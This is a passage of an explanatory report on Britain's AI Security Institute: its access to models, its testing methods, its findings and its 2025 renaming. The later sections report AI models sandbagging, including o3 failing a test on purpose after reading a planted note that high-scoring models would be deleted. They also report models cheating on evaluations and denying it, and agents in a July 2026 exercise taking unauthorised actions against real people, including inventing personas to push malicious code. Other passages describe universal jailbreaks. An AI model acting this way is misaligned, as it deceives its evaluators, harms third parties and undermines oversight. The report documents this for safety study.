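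The companies refused to give Britain the weights. The weights were their most valuable property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from thieves. A copy on a government computer would be another that could be stolen. The companies also feared that if they gave the weights to Britain, other governments, including undemocratic ones, would demand the same.

Relations grew strained, and the government dropped the request. According to TIME, officials had realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and they privately conceded that asking for the weights had been a mistake. They also thought it more important to keep the companies friendly than to win the argument.

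The concession made little difference at the time, because the Institute lacked the equipment and specialists to examine a frontier model's weights. But a chat interface did not allow every kind of test. Geoffrey Irving, then the Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that some experiments could only be done at the companies, at least with the access his team had. He said the Institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

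### Tests without logs

Without the weights, British testers had to send their questions to the companies' computers. Some researchers worried that company staff would watch the tests and adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. A company might also use the questions to train its next model, which would spoil the test and might teach the model something dangerous.

The two sides compromised. The companies would keep no logs of the Institute's tests on their servers, and individual testers would not have to identify themselves. In return, the testers would type no classified information into the models. In evidence to MPs that November, Matt Clifford called this "logging-free access" and said it meant no future model would use the testers' inputs.

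The Institute cannot easily check from outside that a company's servers keep no record. The rule about classified information therefore protects Britain too, since a company that broke its promise would still not obtain state secrets. The arrangement has a disadvantage for the companies, which have to rely on the Institute to tell them what a test found.

### How a harmless question can measure a dangerous skill

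The testers still needed to find out whether a model could help with a biological weapon, without telling it what the government knew about such weapons. Irving's answer was to ask about a harmless virus. He said that a model that can design advanced experiments or give detailed advice for a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

This works because working with either virus takes many of the same skills, such as planning experiments in a sensible order, choosing methods and working out why an attempt failed. Testers can give the model such problems and have specialists judge whether its advice would work. Officials who know which steps are hardest for a weapon-maker can choose a harmless task with similar difficulties, so their secret knowledge improves the test without appearing in it.

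A harmless question also should not trigger a refusal, so the answer reflects what the model can do. Testing the model's safeguards requires separate questions that it ought to refuse. Results for a harmless virus may also not carry over to a dangerous one. If the developer removed material on dangerous viruses from the training data, the test would overstate the risk. If the dangerous virus involves a problem that the harmless one does not, good advice on the harmless one would be weaker evidence that the model could help with the dangerous one.

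### The agreement of 2 November 2023

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced a wider agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the G7 countries, the European Union, Australia, Singapore and South Korea as participants. It also lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine companies instead of the ten listed, probably because he treated Google and Google DeepMind as one.

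Clifford explained the reasoning to MPs six days later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, mostly with its own staff and a few contractors. Clifford thought this was responsible but did not expect such long testing to continue. OpenAI had been the only significant company with that kind of chatbot, but now it had rivals, and each month spent testing a new model would be a month without customers using it. He also shared the government's view that some tests required secret knowledge that companies lacked.

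Clifford described the result as a firm commitment. The companies would work with governments, including national security officials, to test their next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release, which he expected in 2024. The published statement opens more cautiously, saying that governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together. In a press release, the UK government said that companies would no longer be solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe, and that governments hoped to develop shared testing standards "in due course". Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that it was unclear which models governments would test, or when.

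Clifford said China was absent from this agreement because the organisers had always planned one session for countries that already cooperated on security, not because of a quarrel. They had planned it that way, he said, because the testing would be "quite intrusive". He added that Chinese AI companies had no customers outside China and Western ones had none inside it. His point about customers never applied well to models with published weights, because anyone in Britain can download them wherever the developer is.

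Clifford also told MPs that government testers should get a model in whatever form the public will get it. If a company plans to offer only a chatbot, testers need at least the chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data, testers must be able to fine-tune it too, since a malicious customer could use fine-tuning to bring out dangerous abilities. If the company plans to publish the weights, testers need the full model.

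The rule is sensible because it ties the test to what an attacker could do. It also explains why the government could do without GPT-4's weights but would have a much stronger claim to the weights of a model that Meta was about to publish. Clifford presented it as a minimum. Testing a model through a chatbot is a poor guide to its risks if users get past its safeguards after release or thieves steal the weights.

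### Did the companies keep their word?

The promise was slow to produce results. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing the Institute to say what its tests would involve and how long they would take. In April, ten months after Sunak's speech, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet let the Institute test a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to doing so.

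The leading companies then became more forthcoming. By January 2025 the Institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. Three unnamed people told TIME that one of these three was Google's Gemini Ultra. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three models came from the companies that had met Sunak in Downing Street. TIME named no pre-release test of a model from Meta, Mistral, xAI or the other companies that had joined the Bletchley agreement.

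Access also became deeper. In the spring of 2026, the week after Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, the UK government was already reporting the Institute's results in its *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*. Later that year the Institute tested the next version, Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes this test and examines actions that the model took during it without authorisation. Anthropic gave the Institute more than Clifford's minimum, under which it could have asked only for the form of the model that customers would get.

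Some of the promises are now in writing. In December 2025 Google DeepMind and the Institute announced a memorandum of understanding on safety research, under which the company would share its models, data and ideas. Such a memorandum sets out what each side expects of the other and makes it more embarrassing to withdraw quietly, but it rarely creates duties that a court would enforce.

### The interruption of 2026

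In January 2025, TIME suggested that the Institute's American counterpart might be better placed to secure exclusive access, "should it come to that". About twenty months later, the White House asked American companies to let US agencies test first.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | The US temporarily bans foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations, without British testing |
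| 3 September | OpenAI releases its Astra model, which the Institute tests that week |
| 22 September | Anthropic and OpenAI launch further models |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision |

The June ban followed a US Commerce Department warning that users could get past the models' safeguards. By July, the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

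Anthropic bypassed the Institute for the first time with Mythos 5.1, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Anthropic had built the model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, with looser safeguards than ordinary models, so it was the kind of model the Institute had been set up to examine. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office replied only that the Institute still collaborated closely with companies, including Anthropic. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

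Politico's report made it look more like government policy. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on 22 September.

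American officials gave two reasons. The first was security. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that they wanted to make sure US systems were safe before partners received the models. This could justify a short delay, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software gives whoever has it first a chance to repair their own systems. It also meant that Britain would start its repairs later. The second reason, a senior official told Politico, was "because they're American companies", and this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

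The Astra test makes that last claim doubtful. If the policy had covered every new model, OpenAI should not have let the Institute test Astra in early September, unless American agencies had already finished with it. The White House may have applied the policy unevenly, or the official may have made a recent decision sound like an old one.

The British government said little publicly, though Henry de Zoete, the Institute's director, acknowledged that the Institute had no access to Anthropic's model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied for the White House to reverse its ban. The Telegraph credited his efforts when it reported that the Institute would again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Narayan was due to say in a speech the next day that AI companies could not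 be left to regulate themselves.

US officials have not confirmed The Telegraph's account. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) noted that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing five weeks later, also treated access as restored. They put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The Institute had lacked access to Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos 5.1, for longer, since at least 1 September, almost six weeks before the reversal.

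As far as the reports show, the White House only made a request, but after the June ban a company had good reason to treat a request as almost an order. The Institute had spent three years maintaining good relations with the companies, but these were not enough.

### Would a legal duty work better?

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but its government has not introduced a bill to create them. Ministers' answers to MPs and peers about powers for the Institute became less encouraging during 2025. In March, the technology minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still spoke of an ambition to legislate. In July, when an MP asked whether the Institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, did not answer yes or no, but said that existing regulators should oversee most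 AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, took the same position in October when asked about binding regulatory functions.

The case for a duty rests partly on independence. Irving told TIME that the Institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". Because the Institute needs the companies' permission to test their models, it has a reason to be tactful. It often keeps its results private and does not say whether companies acted on them. It cites security and intellectual property, which are real concerns, but outsiders cannot tell whether a wish to stay on good terms also plays a part. With a right of access, the Institute could displease a company without risking its ability to test that company's models.

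A law could also have settled what "early or priority access" left open: which models it covered, how many weeks testers would get and what the penalty for refusing would be. It would treat companies alike, whereas the voluntary system puts the heaviest burden on those that cooperate.

Supporters of the voluntary system can point to the quality of the access. Anthropic disabled safeguards for the Institute, though no law required it to. Companies under a legal duty might let their lawyers decide what to hand over and give only what the law demanded. The Institute would then need the power to specify the form of access, and enough knowledge of each company's systems to know what to ask for. Compulsion could also make engineers less candid in informal conversations, where they may mention a worry before anyone has designed a test for it.

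The voluntary system has a mixed record on speed. It produced some testing before Parliament could have passed a law, and the government and the companies could change the terms as models changed. A statute written in 2023 might have covered chatbots but not agents. But it took well over a year for all three leading companies to let the Institute test a model before release, and a law with a deadline might have made the slower ones act sooner.

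The biggest obstacle to a legal duty is Britain's limited control over American companies. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, has an American parent company. Parliament could forbid a company to sell a model in Britain until the Institute had tested it. A company that valued British customers would probably comply, but it could instead release the model in other countries first. Ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain would be reluctant to start such a dispute.

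A ban on sales would have been least useful in September 2026, because Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain. If Parliament had gone further and demanded access to every frontier model, Anthropic would have faced conflicting orders from Britain and the US government, which had cut off Anthropic's foreign customers three months earlier. Anthropic would almost certainly have obeyed the US government.

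A British law would therefore help most when companies have commercial reasons to delay testing, as they did in 2024. Guarding against a loss of access like the one in 2026 calls for an agreement with the US government, which Narayan had to seek through private lobbying after access had already stopped. Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead suggest that the Institute reduce its dependence by doing more work that needs no privileged access, such as helping British testing firms grow and researching ways to trace what AI agents do. That would make the Institute harder to sideline, but ministers would not learn from this work what an unreleased model can do.

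## How does the Institute test models, and what has it found?

The Institute (AISI) often has little time to examine a model before its release, so it starts with quick automated tests and adds slower ones if the results look worrying. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes three tiers of testing. The automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and a written report. A second round, in which people also explore the model by hand, takes about as long. The most thorough tests can take several weeks.

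This saves time, but if a quick test misses a danger, testing may stop there. The Institute acknowledged that it did not yet know how well the quick tests predicted the results of the slow ones.

### Four kinds of test

The quickest tests are sets of questions. For biology and chemistry, the Institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 questions each, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Another language model marks the answers using a guide written by specialists, and staff compare its marks with human ones. The questions are hard enough that people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry, according to the AI Security Institute. A model's score of 20 per cent may understate its ability, because the testers may have worded their instructions badly or the model might do much better with a search engine.

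In expert red-teaming, a specialist works directly with the model and tries to get dangerous help from it. The specialist may go through the steps of a particular crime and judge how useful the model is at each one, or set a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model gets. This is closer to how a criminal would use a chatbot, but it takes so much staff time that the Institute usually tries each scenario only once. If the model does badly, another expert might still have got more out of it.

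Agent tests give a model tools and a job to finish by itself. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model must break into a practice computer system and find a hidden string of characters. A cyber range is a harder test that simulates a whole network. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers count the steps the model completes.

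A model that stops at step 11 may lack the skill for step 12, or it may have lost track of its plan or used up its computing allowance. Some failures have even less to do with skill. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 records of agent tests and found refusals and faults in tool use.

The most in-depth tests involve human participants. In an uplift study, some people do a task with an AI model and others do it with only the internet. The AI Security Institute asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory procedure for work with viruses. The odds of writing a workable one were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI, with a margin of uncertainty from 2.8 to 7.9. These are odds, not probabilities, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the AI group would have.

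Even if such a study finds no benefit, more practised users or people using a newer model might gain something. An experiment also takes more than a good written procedure. When Hong and colleagues had novices do the laboratory work themselves, AI made no significant difference. The Institute reports that novices in its own studies did succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. But this may be because the keenest participants both asked more questions and worked harder.

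### Inspect

The Institute runs its tests on Inspect, software that it wrote and released to the public in spring 2024. A tester supplies the tasks and chooses the model, the tools it may use and the scoring method. Inspect then gives the model the tasks, runs any agents and scores the results. Testers can run the same test on different models without rebuilding it, and other organisations can repeat it.

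By November 2024, other governments and some leading AI developers were using Inspect, according to Ilott and Leung. That month the Institute released dozens of ready-made tests. It has since added tools for hacking exercises, for running agents in sealed-off environments and for searching the long transcripts agents produce.

### The first year and the Trends Report

The Institute published few results from the 16 models it tested in its first year. In May 2024 it reported on four large language models, and at the end of that year it published its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, run jointly with its American counterpart. TIME wrote in an early profile of Geoffrey Irving that tests by the Institute and others had so far found only limited risks.

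The Institute gave a much fuller account in its Frontier AI Trends Report, which came out on 18 December 2025, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). By then the Institute had studied more than 30 systems. For most of the results, each model attempted each task ten times. The Institute planned regular editions, but nearly a year later it had not published a second one and had released its newer results separately.

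### Chemistry and biology

In 2022 models did about 40 per cent worse than experts on the biology questions. They overtook the experts early in 2024 and scored up to 60 per cent higher by 2025. That 60 per cent is relative to the experts' score of 38 per cent, so the highest model score was about 61 per cent.

The Institute also asks models to write laboratory procedures and scores each procedure out of ten. A procedure that scores less than five lacks something essential. Models first wrote workable procedures in late 2024, and laboratory trials of some of these confirmed that the scores were meaningful.

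The best models did even better at working out why an experiment had gone wrong, scoring almost 90 per cent higher than the experts, who scored 44 per cent. In mid-2025 a model also beat experts for the first time at giving troubleshooting advice from photographs, for instance of a contaminated dish. This could help a novice more than the ability to answer written questions, because a novice may not know how to describe the problem.

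Models were still poor at some longer tasks. They could find the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a small loop of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put them together in the right order.

### Safeguards

When staff test safeguards, they look above all for a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works across many different harmful requests. By the end of 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested.

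Some companies had made their safeguards much harder to get past. The Institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards and more than 7 hours to get past the later one's.

This comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. Other recent systems still failed against simple, widely known attacks, and even the better-defended ones were often weaker outside biology. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The Institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mainly on how much effort a company put into them.

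Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the work, a defence that takes an expert a whole day to break may take much less of their time.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are the hardest to protect. Developers may be able to protect them by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The Institute reported in October 2026 that this worked for open-weight models of proteins, but that further training might undo the protection.

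### Persuasion

On 4 December 2025, the journal Science published a study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues on how well chatbots change people's political opinions. Participants discussed political issues with various models, and the researchers compared the shift in their views with that of a control group.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training a model specifically to persuade made more difference than size. A small open-source model with this training could rival a much larger one, which makes this ability available to many more people. The most effective tactic was to fill the conversation with facts and figures, but this also made the models' claims less accurate.

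Another Institute study, which surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters, had more reassuring results. In the week before the 2024 general election, about 32 per cent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters, asked a chatbot about election topics. In experiments, researching political issues with a chatbot improved people's knowledge almost exactly as much as using a search engine did.

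The two results are compatible because the first study measured what a chatbot can do when someone sets it up to win an argument, while the second looked at people seeking information. They suggest that the danger comes less from ordinary use than from campaigns or governments that build chatbots to persuade.

### How fast are models getting better at hacking?

The Institute tracks progress in hacking by the length of the tasks that models can complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need. Staff timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They have each model attempt all the tasks. Models generally fail more often as tasks get longer, so staff can fit a curve to the results and find the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

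In November 2025 the Institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Dividing 12 by the doubling time gives the number of doublings in a year, and 2 raised to that power gives the growth:

| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in a year | A 16-minute task length after a year |
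|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times | 45 minutes |
| 5 months | 2.4 | 5.3 times | 84 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 2.55 | 5.9 times | 94 minutes |

Any doubling time under five months means more than 5.3-fold growth a year. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months gives eightfold growth, while one of 4.7 months gives about 34-fold growth.

The faster estimate does not depend on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other researchers have found similar rates. Figures from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months for hacking since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

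The estimates for the newest models are much less certain, because only six of the Institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Both models were well ahead of the trend, but the tasks were too easy to measure how far ahead.

The answer also depends on how much computing the testers allow. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and the Institute limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. An agent uses tokens to plan, run commands, notice mistakes and try again. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a model can fail a long task that it would have finished with a higher limit.

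AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks the best models could complete from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in the set was 12 hours when the Institute described the set in May 2026. The larger limit also made the upward trend in task length over the past year about 60 per cent steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

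More computing does not help with every task. On a set of healthcare questions, where models cannot easily check their own work, scores stopped rising within the usual limit. But a hacker can see whether an attack has worked, and a well-funded one can pay for far more than 2.5 million tokens, so the published doubling times probably understate what such an attacker could do.

The cyber ranges allow up to 100 million tokens. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In both ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network, and nobody is defending it. These results show that models can carry out a long attack on a weak target, but a well-defended company would be harder to attack.

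### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. On these tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the cyber ranges, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

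Staff made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. It could also widen again, because GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the Institute had seen. In a later joint test with its American counterpart, the Institute found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models.

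Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. One full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

### Why tests cannot certify that a model is safe

A model that breaks into a practice network once has shown that it can, but a hundred failures would not prove that it can't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. In the Institute's own testing, two weeks of work on one model's instructions and tools raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, so the first score had understated what the model could do.

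Irving made a similar point about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In August 2024 he wrote that "it is not yet possible to build full safety cases" for models much more advanced than those of the time, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. In 2026 he still described the theoretical understanding of machine learning as fragile in The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*.

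The Institute can also learn from the tests a model fails. If a model cannot do even the easy parts of an attack when given good tools and plenty of computing power, it probably cannot carry out the whole attack. The Institute published a template for arguments of this kind in November 2024. But such arguments become harder to make as models improve, and by 2026 the best models were passing nearly all of the Institute's longest hacking tasks.

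### Models that recognise tests

A test is also misleading if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Deliberately doing badly on a test is called sandbagging. The Institute found that models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to escape detection. It then used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models sandbagging unprompted. It found no model reasoning about doing badly on purpose, though in a few cases a model noticed the test and acted differently. The monitor could have missed sandbagging by a model that did not write down its reasoning.

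*Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a clearer case from outside the Institute. During a chemistry test, OpenAI's o3 came across a note warning that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. The researchers had planted the note, so this does not show how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

Models are getting better at recognising tests. In April 2026 the Institute reported that an agent in one of its sealed-off environments had worked out the Institute's name and the identity of a member of staff. By December OpenAI had acknowledged that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

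Apollo Research (2026) argued that outside testers therefore need deeper access, including to models' inner workings. The Institute has tried to detect sandbagging from a model's internal activity. This worked well on small models, but less well on a larger model with a more complicated task.

### Cheating

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, describes models that searched the internet for solutions or attacked the testing software instead of the intended target. All the models in the study tried to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8 per cent of attempts for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

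Asking the models about their cheating did not help much, because they did not reliably admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing scores and believe no successful cheating has affected those scores, but the reading takes time. That same month, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that the pace of AI development and the cost of computing were already straining testers.

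### The incident of July 2026

A few days later, the Institute's own testing went wrong. Staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. To see the models' full capabilities, they had switched off the companies' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

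In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July, but staff noticed it only on 28 July, when a security system flagged unusual internet traffic. They stopped all the runs within an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

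The Institute had made the behaviour more likely in some runs, where faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The Institute could not be sure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The agents did not try to break out of their sealed-off environment.

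Even so, it was stronger evidence about loss of control than the Institute had at the time of the Trends Report, when it had seen no model try to sandbag or copy itself without prompting. The Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Meanwhile, the Institute had built a simulation of the same kind of attack, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra misbehaved more often than the company's earlier models.

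### Results the public cannot see

The Trends Report names no models or companies in its results, although the Institute has named the models in many of its 2026 posts on hacking. A hospital choosing a chatbot cannot learn from the report which system took 10 minutes to jailbreak and which took 7 hours. The Institute also withholds details of its most dangerous tasks, because publishing them could help attackers. Outside scientists cannot check whether those tasks are realistic or marked fairly, and have to trust the Institute's account of its most important results.

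## What changed when "Safety" became "Security" in February 2025?

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute was becoming the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications". These included people using AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

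Kyle also said that the Institute's work "won't change". This was hard to reconcile with the rest of his announcement, in which he gave the Institute a new team and told it which subjects not to work on.

### What Kyle announced

The new team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse. Earlier that month, ministers had announced plans to outlaw possessing AI tools optimised for making such images.

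The Institute would also work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. Not all of this was new. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the Institute's staff were already working closely with the defence laboratory to assess scientific abilities that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

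The most disputed part of the announcement was that the Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle told the committee that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge supported people developing ways to reduce discrimination, and it had a programme on AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy enough to use. In his written statement to Parliament the same day, he said the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

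Two other points in the letter received less attention. Kyle had told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers published the weights. He also cited a warning from Yoshua Bengio's international scientific report that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The press release had not mentioned loss of control, but Kyle told Parliament that it remained part of the Institute's job.

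### The agreement with Anthropic

On the day of the Munich speech, the government published an agreement with Anthropic. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They also hoped to work together on scientific research, support for start-ups and secure supplies for Britain's AI infrastructure. Anthropic would continue to research the risks of AI with the Institute.

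The memorandum was voluntary and did not commit the government to buying anything. But Anthropic later announced that DSIT had chosen it to help build an assistant for the government's website, GOV.UK. The assistant would start by helping people find work and training. DSIT was then relying on Anthropic's models for a public service while its own Institute tested them for dangers.

This gave the department a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic. The Institute's published results show no obvious sign that the Institute held back. In 2026, for example, it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken most of the unauthorised actions in its hacking exercise. Outsiders cannot check whether the Institute was equally frank in the results it kept private.

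### Why drop the word "safety"?

In English, "safety" usually suggests protection from accidents and "security" protection from enemies. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* points out that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. Kyle explained that "security" described the Institute better. Ian Hogarth, its chair, agreed that it had focused on security "from the start".

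They had a good case, since three national-security officials had joined the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023, and the Institute's first published tests, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology. Even so, Beaumont (2025), the Institute's next director, described more of a change than Kyle had, writing in *Our 2025 year in review* that the Institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

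Other observers thought Kyle was trying to please Washington. Days before his announcement, US vice-president JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios linked the new name to the Trump administration's move away from safety as a main goal of AI policy. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, thought Britain was falling into "lockstep" with President Trump.

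Britain had also joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that 60 nations endorsed it, including France, China and India. The British government objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security.

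Vance's speech probably did not cause the change, because planning a joint team with another ministry and negotiating an agreement with a company take more than a few days. But Trump had been in office since January and had already revoked President Biden's order on AI safeguards, so British ministers had some time to see where American policy was heading. Some members of Congress had been avoiding the word "safety" even earlier. In 2024, a committee approved a bill that would have set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

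Kyle's mention of freedom of speech is more suggestive than the timing. DSIT had given the Institute the job of testing models for discrimination and manipulation, but never the job of deciding what people could say. Excluding freedom of speech from its work therefore changed little or nothing, but it did address an American complaint that safety rules led to censorship. The Center for AI Policy also said that some people had come to associate AI safety with emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in the United States.

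Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made the complaint about censorship in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which announced that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The statement was issued on 3 June 2025, more than three months after Kyle's speech, so Britain did not copy the American name change, though it may have anticipated American policy.

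The two governments also gave their institutes different jobs. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to resist unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. Kyle had asked the British institute to consider dangers whose full extent nobody yet knew. The two bodies still had enough in common to cooperate. The governments described a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation" in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and Britain.

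Ministers may have hoped that the new name would protect the Institute's standing in Washington, but the results were mixed. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star. By September the White House was asking American companies to withhold new models from it. Moving closer to Washington could also make it harder for the Institute to act as an honest broker on technical questions, a role Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it can play partly because neither of the two AI superpowers created it.

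### The critics

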